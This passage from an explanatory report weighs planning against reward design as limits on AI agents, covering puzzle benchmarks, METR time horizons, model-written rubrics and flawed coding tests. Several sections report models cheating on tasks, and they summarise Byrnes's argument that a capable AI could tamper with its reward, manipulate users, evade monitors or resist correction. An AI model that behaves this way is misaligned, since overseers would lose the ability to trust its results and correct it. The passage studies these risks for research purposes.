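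Ge and colleagues also tested whether video generators could serve as world models by having them show a puzzle being solved. In one set of tests, up to 35% of the videos ended with a solved puzzle, but none of the 1,890 videos was free of illegal states and moves along the way. A planner that relied on them would often choose actions that couldn't work, which is the kind of problem LeCun worries about.

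A correct reward didn't fix this in a small model. Ge and colleagues first trained a two-billion-parameter model on correct answers without worked reasoning, then used RL that rewarded a plan only if it solved the puzzle. The model's average score rose from 14% to 52% on recognition but only from 0.2% to 6.3% on planning, and its score on the pipe puzzles stayed at zero. If a model never connects the pipes, RL has no successful plans to reinforce. A larger model, or one that could see the result of each move during training, might learn more.

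### When nobody states the goal

In all of these puzzles, the model is given the goal. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, places an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve, without telling it the goal. The agent has to experiment, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used context-management features from OpenAI, the model's developer. These features affect which parts of its earlier work the model can still use as the task continues.

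The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and even that is a large improvement in six months. The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores is also evidence that part of the planning depends on records outside the neural network, much as a person solving a long problem depends on notes. An agent that forgets what a button did has to test it again, and may never combine it with what it learns later.

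This seems to conflict with Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, who found that the choice of model mattered more than the software around it. Their tasks were short, though, and an agent had little history to manage. Memory probably becomes more important as tasks get longer.

ARC-AGI-3 also makes it harder to separate planning from reward. The agent has to infer what the designers count as winning, so it must learn something like a reward function before it can plan well. Astra's results suggest that frontier models can now do this in small artificial worlds.

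### Tasks that take hours

METR, which evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software-related tasks. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. It couldn't be more precise because it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

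A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours still fails at half of the tasks of that length, so it can't be relied on to work alone for two working days. Its horizon for 80% success is shorter. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour, the 80% horizon would be about 5 hours and the 99% horizon only 14 minutes. Real failures don't follow such a neat rule, but the example shows why the 50% figure isn't enough for someone who needs reliable work.

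Cheating makes the measurement much less certain. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, succeeding honestly in four, cheating in three and failing in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if we leave out the cheating attempts and 70% if we count them as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so this task would be beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. Because the test has few very long tasks, how we count a few cheating attempts can change the estimate greatly.

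The highest figure therefore shouldn't count as evidence of excellent planning at the assigned tasks. Finding a way to cheat can also take planning, so the lowest figure may underestimate how well the model can plan when it works toward a goal other than the assigned one.

Time horizons also measure more than planning. A model might complete a 16-hour programming task because it already knows the libraries, writes code quickly and can run the tests after every change. Someone negotiating a contract or running a clinical trial gets far less feedback of that kind.

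### Which planning problems remain

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished work to agents using Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. We can't tell from two cases whether the agents planned badly or had poor judgement about what makes research worthwhile. If the problem was judgement, better planning might only help agents produce research that isn't worthwhile more efficiently.

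Robots have more basic difficulties. Even LeCun's hierarchical planner failed in 3 of every 10 attempts to move a cup. A program can easily check the cup's final position, so these failures are hard to blame on not knowing what counts as success. The robot has to predict the effects of its movements well enough to choose good ones.

Planning is no longer the main obstacle for many tasks with written rules, a clear goal and a way to check progress. A language model has now beaten competition-winning planners, so the claim that language models can't plan is hard to defend, even if the model used far more computing power. Programming has many of the same advantages, which probably helps explain why agents can program for hours.

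Planning still looks like a serious obstacle when a system has to predict physical events from images, or when it can't undo its mistakes. For projects lasting months, there is too little evidence to tell whether failures come from bad planning, poor memory or a wrong idea of what success is. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was fast enough that current failures are weak evidence of a permanent limit. But programmers could score every ARC-AGI-3 environment automatically, and nobody can yet do that for most long projects.

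## Whether rewards can be written and trusted without experts

Most long projects have no automatic score, and experts would need a long time to write one for every field. Language models might do this instead. They can already write rewards useful for training, but it is less clear that those rewards measure what people want.

### Reward code for simulated robots

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 received a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, but no existing reward. It wrote 16 reward functions as Python programs. The researchers used each working program to train a robot controller and scored the results with a separate measure of success. They then showed GPT-4 the best program and a summary of how each part of its reward had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 new versions.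 For each task, the team ran five searches of five rounds each, which produced 400 candidate rewards in total.

The summaries matter because a low success score doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose a robot hand has to turn a cube to a certain position, and the reward gives points for turning the cube and for keeping the fingers close to it. If the points for keeping the fingers close quickly reach their maximum while the points for turning stay flat, GPT-4 can give turning more weight. Without the summaries, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

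In the full test of 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot, Ma and colleagues compared GPT-4's rewards with those written by the reinforcement learning researchers who had designed the tasks. They report that GPT-4's rewards did better on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. However, in their detailed results, GPT-4 matched or beat the humans on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is also 83%, so the figure probably includes ties. The training settings had been chosen to suit the human rewards, which favoured the humans. But GPT-4 could try hundreds of rewards and see how well each worked, and the human designers may have tried far fewer.

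GPT-4 could also start from the human rewards and improve them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. That fits the grid experiment by Booth and her colleagues, in which a sensible ranking of the four situations could still produce a bad reward.

The people who made the benchmarks had already defined success in code, though, so GPT-4 didn't have to. For the 20 two-handed tasks, that code returned 1 for success and 0 for failure. GPT-4 was solving the optimal reward problem that Singh and his colleagues had described, in which the designer's goal is already fixed.

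In a further experiment, the researchers taught a simulated humanoid to run using a person's descriptions of what was wrong with its movements in place of the benchmark's measure of success. GPT-4 revised the reward after each description. Twenty people then watched videos of this runner and of one trained with GPT-4's original best reward. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human feedback, which was a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait. People without special training could see this difference in a video, though the benchmark didn't measure it.

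The more recent results mentioned earlier show the same problem. Rewards written by language models far outperformed those written by people, but they sometimes taught robots harmful movements. A model can be very good at finding a reward that raises a given score even if the score leaves out something important.

### Rubrics written by models

Most professional work lacks even a simple measure of success, so developers use rubrics. Researchers can test whether experts need to write them by training the same model twice on the same prompts and changing only who writes the rubrics.

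*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compared rubrics written by people with rubrics written by o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The human rubrics led to better results on seven of nine measures, by up to 9.4 points. The o3-mini rubrics were ahead on the other two by less than half a point. They were often only slightly better than having a model give each answer an overall grade without a rubric.

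*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that model-written rubrics for medical questions worked better when the model could consult a reference answer while writing them. It concludes that purely synthetic rubrics still miss subtle criteria needed for high-stakes work. *RubricRAG* (2026), which also used medical questions, similarly found that models may capture the general intent of doctors' rubrics but don't reproduce their fine clinical detail.

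In an example from *RubricBench* (2026), a user asks for a program that can't be built as described. The human-written rubric requires the answer to say so, while the model-written one checks things like whether the program uses certain libraries. The model's rubric therefore accepts a program that only looks complete and rejects one that does part of the job and is open about the rest. Training on the model's rubric would teach a model to hide the problem. The best automatic method in the study recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria, even though it started from broad criteria that people had chosen.

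Surge, one of the companies that sells expert data, makes a similar argument. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) describe a user who summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help with their Spanish. A rubric that takes the request literally would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Surge's experts therefore read several answers and write down what the user probably wants before they write any criteria.

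Surge trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with expert rubrics. On new prompts, the share of criteria it met rose by 15.5 percentage points, almost to the level of a model about 60 times larger without this training. It also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests. This is good evidence that a fairly small number of expert rubrics can teach skills that carry over to other tasks, but we can't tell from these gains how well model-written rubrics would have worked on the same prompts.

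The experts' advantage may also depend on keeping the rubric fixed. As a model improves, some criteria stop being useful. For example, once every answer about a feverish baby recommends urgent care, a criterion that rewards this advice gives all the answers the same points and can't guide further training.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve this by training a model to write new criteria as it learns. The model writes eight answers to a question, reads them and proposes four sets of extra criteria. A frozen copy of the original model removes criteria that are wrong, unsupported or redundant. The model then earns rewards for answers that meet the criteria, for criteria that distinguish between its answers, and for sets that rank the answers roughly as the other sets do. Training drops old criteria once every answer meets them.

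The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 3,000 questions from HealthBench and tested on others.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.19 |
| Fixed, model-written | 38.89 |
| Fixed, expert-written | 41.83 |
| Evolving, starting from expert rubrics | 44.64 |
| Evolving, starting from model rubrics | 45.13 |

When rubrics were fixed, the expert-written ones did about three points better. When rubrics evolved, the expert-written ones did half a point worse, a difference too small to mean much given how much repeated training runs varied. So in this experiment, updating the rubric mattered more than having an expert write the first version.

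This is some of the best evidence that models can be trained without expert rubrics, but four sets of criteria from one model can agree because they share the same mistake. The test also used doctors' criteria to score the answers, and without those criteria Guan and colleagues would have found it much harder to show that their automatic rubrics worked.

Automatic methods for writing rubrics are still improving. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates several rubrics, chooses the one that best separates good answers from bad, adds missing criteria and removes weak ones. Across five benchmarks, its scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best competing automatic method's did. Because this comparison uses expert rubrics as the standard, it can't show that an automatic rubric is better than an expert's.

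### Learning a standard from examples

Experts might also contribute by providing examples of good work instead of writing rubrics. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses this approach for writing, because the model grader it tested tended to rate text written by models above text by human experts. Training against such a grader would worsen the faults a model's writing already has.

The method shows a model the beginning of a good piece of human writing and has it write its own continuation. A rubric writer then learns to produce criteria that score the human continuation higher than the model's. The model trains on those criteria, and the process repeats until the rubric writer can no longer find a difference. The standard comes from work that expert authors have already done, much as it came from existing software in the proposal by Barnett and his colleagues.

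*AdvancedIF* (2025) uses another compromise. It trains a model on thousands of expert-written rubrics to write rubrics for new prompts. Experts then only have to write enough examples for the model to learn from, and they can check a sample of its work.

Models don't always need this help. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model's criteria guided revisions of written work about as well as human-curated criteria, and sometimes slightly better. But the study used the criteria to suggest improvements. Using them as a reward is more demanding, because training may repeat a silly suggestion thousands of times where a writer could ignore it.

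Models seem close to being able to write most of the criteria, but people still provide much of the evidence about which criteria are right. A company could therefore need fewer experts, though it would still need some. Their remaining work may also be the hardest to hand over to models, since it includes noticing when a request is impossible or when an impressive answer is bad.

### Tasks that models set themselves

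A training system also needs tasks. In programming, a model can invent them and a computer can work out the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes and solves tasks made from a program, an input and an output.

Suppose the program reverses a list and removes the first item, so [2, 5, 9] becomes [5, 2]. The model can practise by predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that would produce a given output, or working out the program from several examples. The system rejects programs that are unsafe or don't always give the same result. It checks proposed tasks by running the code, so no expert has to write an answer key.

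The task also has to be neither too easy nor impossible. *Absolute Zero* sets the proposing role's reward to the share of attempts at the task that fail, or to zero if they all fail. A task solved in a quarter of attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in every attempt earns 0. This automates part of the work that environment builders do when they replace tasks that have become too easy.

Mathematics has a similar advantage when a program can check every step of a proof. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

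In both cases, the checker can verify whether an answer is correct but not whether the task was worth setting. A model could invent thousands of spreadsheet problems and calculate the totals perfectly without learning that refunds might be on another sheet. Practising on invented problems may still make it better at programming or reasoning in general. Whether that is enough to replace experts depends on Ngo's question about easy and hard paths. The less skills carry over between fields, the more each field needs its own realistic tasks.

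### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton, who both worked on *Reward is enough*, want AI systems to learn more from "grounded" rewards, which are based on what happens after the system acts. An expert who approves a cake recipe is predicting that the cake will taste good, whereas someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it does. Their other examples of grounded rewards include exam results for a language tutor and strength measurements for a system that designs materials.

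They argue that a system trained on experts' predictions can't find good ideas that experts would reject. Their example is an AI trained on the best human answers from 300 years ago. It might learn to explain every physical problem with Newton's mechanics, and would have no reason to discover quantum mechanics unless it could run experiments and learn from the results.

A single measurement would be a poor goal for an assistant with many different tasks. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest using a neural network to combine measurements according to what the user wants. If a user asks to become fitter, the reward might start with equal weights on daily steps and hours of sleep. Suppose the assistant then persuades the user to take long walks at midnight. Steps increase, but the user sleeps badly and complains, so the network gives sleep more weight. In this way, a little feedback from the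 user could guide a lot of learning from measurements.

Rewards based on measured results could replace expert judgement where those results arrive quickly and are easy to measure. They work less well for a decision like closing an office. Suppose closing an office raises annual profit by $50,000 on average, while everything else that affects profit typically moves it by $500,000 in either direction. A company would need results from about 400 similar closures to reduce the typical error in the average to $25,000, half the size of the effect. An experienced accountant's opinion is less direct evidence, but it is available immediately. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the delay, noting that even an AI-designed drug would need real-world trials.

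Byrnes agrees with them that future AI systems will probably learn mostly from experience and become extremely capable. But he objects that none of the rewards they describe would make such a system safe. If the reward comes from fitness measurements, a sufficiently powerful system could tamper with the measurements or force the user to exercise. If the reward depends on the user's feedback, the system could manipulate or threaten the user into giving good feedback.

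Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every available combination leads to dangerous behaviour. Silver and Sutton expect that people could correct a bad reward in time. In the thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, for example, they expect signs of human concern to change the reward before the AI uses up the Earth's resources. Byrnes replies that an AI good enough at planning would expect this correction, treat it as an obstacle, and perhaps behave well until people could no longer stop it.

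Silver and Sutton acknowledge that more safety research is needed and that their approach doesn't guarantee good behaviour. They and Byrnes disagree about what happens as the system becomes more capable. Engineers can usually watch today's agents for problems and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while but eventually fail, because the system will be able to plan around the engineers.

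As with LeCun's design, Byrnes's objection concerns safety, and it assumes that grounded rewards would succeed in producing a capable system.

### Errors in the tests

Rewards can also be wrong in more ordinary ways. Software should be one of the easiest fields to grade, because tests can check code automatically, but OpenAI has found serious errors in two of the best-known programming benchmarks.

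SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems that professional developers had already screened. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 16% of the full benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the full benchmark, because flawed tests make models fail and the audit looked at problems that models often failed. In July, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, to be broken.

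A flawed test does more damage in training than in an exam. Suppose a task asks for a new function without giving its name, but the test accepts only one name. A model makes 16 correct attempts, and only one happens to use that name. Under DeepSeek's method, that attempt gets a weight of about +3.87, and each of the others gets −0.26. Training then pushes the model strongly toward a name it had no good reason to choose and away from 15 correct solutions.

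The model may have used that name because it had seen the answer before. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. A reward based on these tests could therefore favour memory over programming skill.

These audits weaken the case for automatic checking, but they don't show that experts are the solution, since developers had screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Both people and models make fewer mistakes when they test the grader as well as the answer. At Surge, for instance, whoever writes a criterion grades an answer by hand and checks that the model grader gives the same verdict. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the grader's verdict changes too. According to Mehta and colleagues, this process exposed a problem with a criterion requiring a poem to avoid alliteration, when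 the grader flagged the phrase "his heart".

A language model could automate much of this checking by making the edits, but someone still has to know the correct verdict. If the same model writes the criterion, edits the answer and grades it, one misunderstanding could affect all three steps.

### Better planners and imperfect rewards

A better planner can make a reward's errors more serious, as happened with the corridor's bonus for moving right. Byrnes gives the more worrying example of an AI rewarded for increasing the balance of a bank account. A limited system might earn money in the ways its designers expected, but a more capable one with the same reward might find strategies they hadn't considered, such as borrowing the money or breaking into the bank's computers.

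In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained AI agents of different ability on imperfect rewards for tasks such as controlling traffic. More capable agents often got more of the imperfect reward while doing worse at the intended task, and sometimes their behaviour changed suddenly once they passed a certain level of ability.

In one traffic task, the aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward measured average speed. A larger network learned to stop cars from joining the motorway so that those already on it could keep moving fast. For example, if nine cars travel at 100 km/h while one waits at the entrance, the average speed is 90 km/h. If letting the last car in slows everyone to 70 km/h, the average falls, even though the waiting car can now complete its journey.

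In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then selected answers that an imitation scored highly, or trained a language model to produce them, and scored the answers with the original. The original's scores first rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

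When they chose the best of many answers, the gain in the original's score roughly followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant α describes the initial benefit, and β describes how quickly errors in the imitation start to matter. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain reaches its maximum of 2.5 at d = 5 and disappears at d = 10. The imitation may still be giving higher and higher scores at that point.

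But when a larger language model produced the answers, it exploited the imperfect reward about as much as a smaller one did. Larger reward models held up better. So in this experiment, the amount of optimisation and the quality of the reward mattered much more than the size of the model being trained. This is evidence against the idea that every increase in capability makes reward hacking worse.

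More recent measurements are mixed too. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. One likely reason is that the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. The same model can therefore cheat at very different rates depending on how the test is designed.

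Some newer models cheat less. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported that they were 65% less likely than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks where this was a particular problem. The new models were also more capable, so developers can reduce cheating while improving performance. Some of the people Barber and Denain spoke to also said that models had become less prone to reward hacking. Still, cheating remained common enough in June 2026 that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

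Companies have a strong reason to keep working on reward hacking, because a model that fakes its results isn't very useful. Some people hope that developers will have to solve the problem to build highly capable AI at all, and that the same methods will help make it safe. That seems plausible for cheating that customers notice, but less so for cheating that nobody detects, which doesn't reduce the developer's sales and may even raise the model's scores.

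A lower measured rate of cheating also leaves some doubt about what a model has learned. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 attempts and a monitor catches 15 of them. After training that penalises the cheating it catches, the monitor finds one case. The model may be cheating once, or six times, including the five cases the monitor always missed. Byrnes thinks this difference becomes critical in very capable systems, because the learner cannot distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught.

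One way to reduce the danger is to reward only short-term results. An AI with no goals beyond the next hour has little reason to spend months gaining control over its own reward. But Byrnes points out that it would also have little reason to plan well for the long term, which is a large part of what Silver and Sutton want these systems to do.

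## Experiments that would separate the positions

Most studies so far changed either the planner or the reward and held the other fixed. LeCun's robot experiments kept the same goal and improved the planning, while the work with GPT-4 kept the same learner and improved the reward. Each shows that the factor it changed matters, but neither can show which factor matters more.

### Changing the planner and the reward together

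A more direct test would build four systems for the same tasks: a weak planner and a strong one, each trained once with a simple reward and once with a reward made by experts. Researchers would judge all four by a separate measure of success that played no part in training. These results are invented:

| | Simple reward | Expert-made reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 20% | 50% |
| Strong planner | 60% | 65% |

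The expert reward adds 30 points to the weak planner's score but only 5 to the strong one's. Better planning adds 40 points with the simple reward and 15 with the expert one. Developers with different planners would therefore disagree about how much rewards matter, and each would be right about their own system. The average gain is 17.5 points from the expert reward and 27.5 from better planning, but no system in the table gains either amount.

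If planning is the bottleneck, the strong planner should clearly outperform the weak one even with the simple reward. If the strong planner did little better until experts rewrote the reward, that would be evidence against this view. Mechanize's account of legal work predicts something like that. The weak and strong planners might score 10% and 15% with the simple reward, but 20% and 70% with the expert one. If the strong planner scored lower than the weak one with the simple reward, that would suggest it had found and exploited errors in the reward. Marblestone's claim is mainly about how fast people learn, so the test should also count training attempts. If a richer reward didn't reduce the number needed, that would be evidence against his claim.

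The answer also depends on how much effort goes into the planner and the reward. Suppose the strong planner cost $10 million and the expert reward $500,000. Each point gained over the baseline of the weak planner and simple reward would then cost $250,000 through planning and about $17,000 through the reward. Researchers could spend the same amount on each and repeat the test at several budgets. They would still have to decide whether to count the decades of research behind an existing planner or the years an expert spent learning the job.

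Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran a small version of this experiment in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. A simulated bird lives on nine squares that form three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at its end. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The plain reward is 1 per worm. The improved reward adds a weighted bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same state. An action last taken 2 steps ago earns 0.5 before weighting, and one last taken 20 steps ago earns 0.95, so the bird explores systematically instead of wandering at random. A computer searched for the best weights separately for each planning depth, from 0 to 9 moves.

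With no planning, the bird moved randomly whatever the reward. When it planned eight or more moves ahead, it could foresee reaching the worm from anywhere, and no reward did better than the plain one. Between those depths, the improved reward helped a lot, and in some cases a bird using it did at least as well as one that looked two moves further ahead with the plain reward.

This supports the idea that a good reward can substitute for planning, but the simple reward, a count of worms eaten, measured exactly what the designers wanted. An expert-made reward for a legal brief has to define a good brief as well as guide the learner towards one. Better planning can replace the guidance but can't correct a wrong definition, so the experiment needs repeating on tasks where the simple reward leaves out something important.

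In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 15 language models, which both solved 4,444 problems and checked solutions without an answer key. When they kept only the solutions that GPT-4o accepted, the performance gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%. GPT-4o helped strong solvers much less, partly because their mistakes were harder to spot. But the study used the checkers to filter answers, not to train the solvers, and solving problems takes more than planning.

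Researchers could also vary the quality of the reward in steps. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) builds checkers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of incorrect programs. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 20 are correct. If the checkers never reject a correct program, the share of accepted programs that are correct rises from 20% with no checking to 25%, 33% and 50% with the three checkers. Training the same planner against each checker would show whether success rises steadily as the reward improves or only after the reward reaches a certain quality.

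### How earlier training can hide a bad reward

A language model's earlier training can make the reward look less important than it is. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) discusses the finding that random rewards can improve Qwen models' performance in mathematics. It suggests that a model which already tends to answer correctly will mostly receive its random rewards for correct answers, so training makes those answers even more common. OLMo 3, which has a weaker background in mathematics, doesn't show this improvement.

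*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar difference. Qwen2.5-7B still did reasonably well in mathematics after training on spurious rewards, while Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing meaningful from them. Neither model was well suited to hard logic problems, and spurious rewards didn't help either one there. Someone who ran the crossed experiment only with Qwen in mathematics could easily conclude that the reward hardly matters.

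A model can also be too weak before reinforcement learning to benefit from any reward. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, among models with 70 to 500 million parameters, those worst at predicting text gained little or nothing from reinforcement learning. They resemble the bird with a planning depth of zero. The crossed experiment should therefore use several starting models and include a random reward as a control.

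### Removing the experts

To test whether reward design requires experts, researchers could ask experts, laypeople and language models to write graders for the same tasks, with equal time and money. They would train a separate copy of the same model on each set of graders. Other experts would then judge the models' outputs without knowing which graders each model was trained on.

The researchers should count wrong passes and wrong failures separately. Suppose a model writes 100 memos, and 40 are good. A lenient grader passes 38 of the good ones and 12 of the bad ones, while a strict grader passes 26 good ones and no bad ones. Both make 14 mistakes, but 24% of the memos the lenient grader passes are bad, and training would encourage more like them. The strict grader's mistakes may only slow learning, unless the good memos it fails have something in common.

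In writing tasks, model graders and rubrics generated by language models may well share a bias. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that a model grader was biased against expert human writing, and the same bias appeared in model-generated rubrics.

If rewards must come from experts, graders written by experts should lead to clearly better work than graders written by laypeople or language models, especially in fields where people find it hard to explain their judgements. Equally good results from laypeople's graders would be strong evidence against this. Equally good results from language models' graders would be harder to interpret, because the models learned from text that experts had written. A company could then stop hiring experts for that task, but the task might still have needed expert knowledge.

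If experts invent the tasks for all three groups, the experiment can't show whether laypeople would have thought to put the refunds on a separate sheet. A second version should therefore have each group invent its own tasks, and then test all the trained models on the same new work.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. *GenRubric* (2026) compares how model-written and expert-written rubrics rank answers to 700 questions in healthcare, finance, law and research. The experts' ranking is the standard, so a model-written rubric can at best match it. *RubricArmor* (2026) trains three models on rubrics that several automatic methods produced for 2,000 questions, but GPT-4.1 judges the results. Tkachenko and colleagues, who work at the data company Handshake AI, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on their automatic rubrics, and it did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained with the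 best competing automatic method. None of these comparisons is a substitute for having new experts judge the results blind.

Comparing the text of the rubrics isn't enough either. *RubricRAG* found that rubrics a model wrote without examples shared few words with ones people wrote, but two rubrics can use different words and still reward the same answers.

Researchers also need to recheck the graders after training. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect, so a grader that passes few wrong answers at the start may pass many more by the end. Several experts should judge each answer, because doctors disagreed about more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases.

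### A nearly perfect reward or a nearly perfect search

Another approach is to remove almost all the errors from the reward and see which failures remain. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so when a model fails to find one, a grading error is almost certainly not the cause. LeCun and others who emphasise planning would expect many failures to remain and more search to reduce them.

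*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) comes close to this test. It trains a model in Dafny, a programming language with a checker that tries to prove that code meets its specification. On a separate set of 110 repair tasks, the model's success rate rose from 54.5% to 70.0%. The model hadn't trained in Verus, a similar system for Rust, but its success rate at writing code there rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. However, the share of its Verus output that the checker couldn't parse also rose, from 51.0% to 70.4%.

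The remaining failures in Verus seem to come more from bad syntax than from bad strategy, so even without grading errors, we can't attribute all of them to planning. The checker also can't verify that the specification describes what the user wanted.

Even an exact reward can give a model too little feedback to learn from. If a model finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each problem, it will succeed on only about one problem in 625. To find out whether the model fails because of poor planning or too little feedback, researchers could give one copy ten times as much search and train another with rewards for useful intermediate results. If the extra search helped little and the intermediate rewards helped a lot, that would be evidence against planning being the bottleneck.

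Perfect search is possible when a problem is small. With ten deliveries, a computer can compare every possible order and find the shortest route. If customers still complain, the problem isn't the search. The reward may have counted only distance, when one customer needed a delivery before noon. In their grid experiment, Booth and her colleagues could likewise work out the best policy for each reward, so when that policy failed at the task, the fault was in the reward.

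But perfect search also needs an accurate world model. In a second experiment, Sorg and colleagues hid the worm until the bird was on the same square. The bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it had no record of which corridors it had already searched.

| Bird | Steps per worm |
|---|---|
| Full planning, plain reward | about 116,000 |
| Random movement | 167 |
| Full planning, improved reward | 13 |
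| Full planning that tracks where the worm could be | 9 |

With the plain reward, unlimited planning did far worse than moving at random. The improved reward fixed most of the problem, even though the cause was the bird's inadequate picture of the world. The bonus for neglected actions compensated by sending the bird to places it hadn't visited recently. Fixing a problem by changing one component therefore doesn't prove that the component caused it.

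### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

If training on tasks with automatic checks also made models better at tasks without them, companies would need far fewer rewards written by experts. Barnett and colleagues predict that training across thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. If experts have to write rewards for each field, models should improve mostly in the fields they were trained in.

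The best-controlled study is *Where and What to Reward?* by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026). They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer with a known one or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. AlpacaEval, the conversation test in the table, measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference model's, with a correction for length.

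| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Mixed subjects, checker | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on checked mathematics improved the model's conversation 45% as much as training on conversation did, and 71% as much on a second conversation test. A lot of the improvement transferred, but the transfer levelled off. Another team's model, trained with a checker on 46 times as many mixed prompts, scored only 30.3% in conversation.

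In the other direction, training on conversation improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. This counts against the view that reasoning requires a precise reward, but it also fits the idea that most of the ability was already in the model.

The success scores depend heavily on which model judges the answers. When Yin and colleagues changed the judge from a Qwen model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the score of 61.2% fell to 21.9% and the score of 29.9% fell to 8.9%. The order stayed the same, so the comparison probably holds, but the gap shrank from 31.3 percentage points to 13.0. The study also covers only single answers in conversation, not long professional projects.

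Other starting models can give different results. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

They explain this with a simplified model in which training changes how often a language model uses each of its strategies. Suppose it uses algebra on 50% of problems, exhaustive search on 30% and diagrams on 20%, and only the first two work on the training problems. Training removes the diagrams and keeps the other two in their original ratio, giving 62.5% algebra and 37.5% search. If these preferences carry over to a new problem, the model will do better if algebra works and fail if only a diagram works. This fits some of their observations. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66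 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, so training may also bring out strategies that were very rare before.

Studies from 2025 mostly found that training on mathematics improved other skills only modestly. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* measures transfer by dividing the gain on other tasks by the gain in mathematics. By this measure, reinforcement learning consistently transferred better than training on worked examples, which often made models worse at tasks that don't require reasoning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* also found that reinforcement learning preserved other skills better, but that gains outside mathematics were limited. In *X-Reasoner*, adding reinforcement learning on mathematics after training on worked examples raised scores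 on other subjects and on questions with images by 0.7 to 2.9 points.

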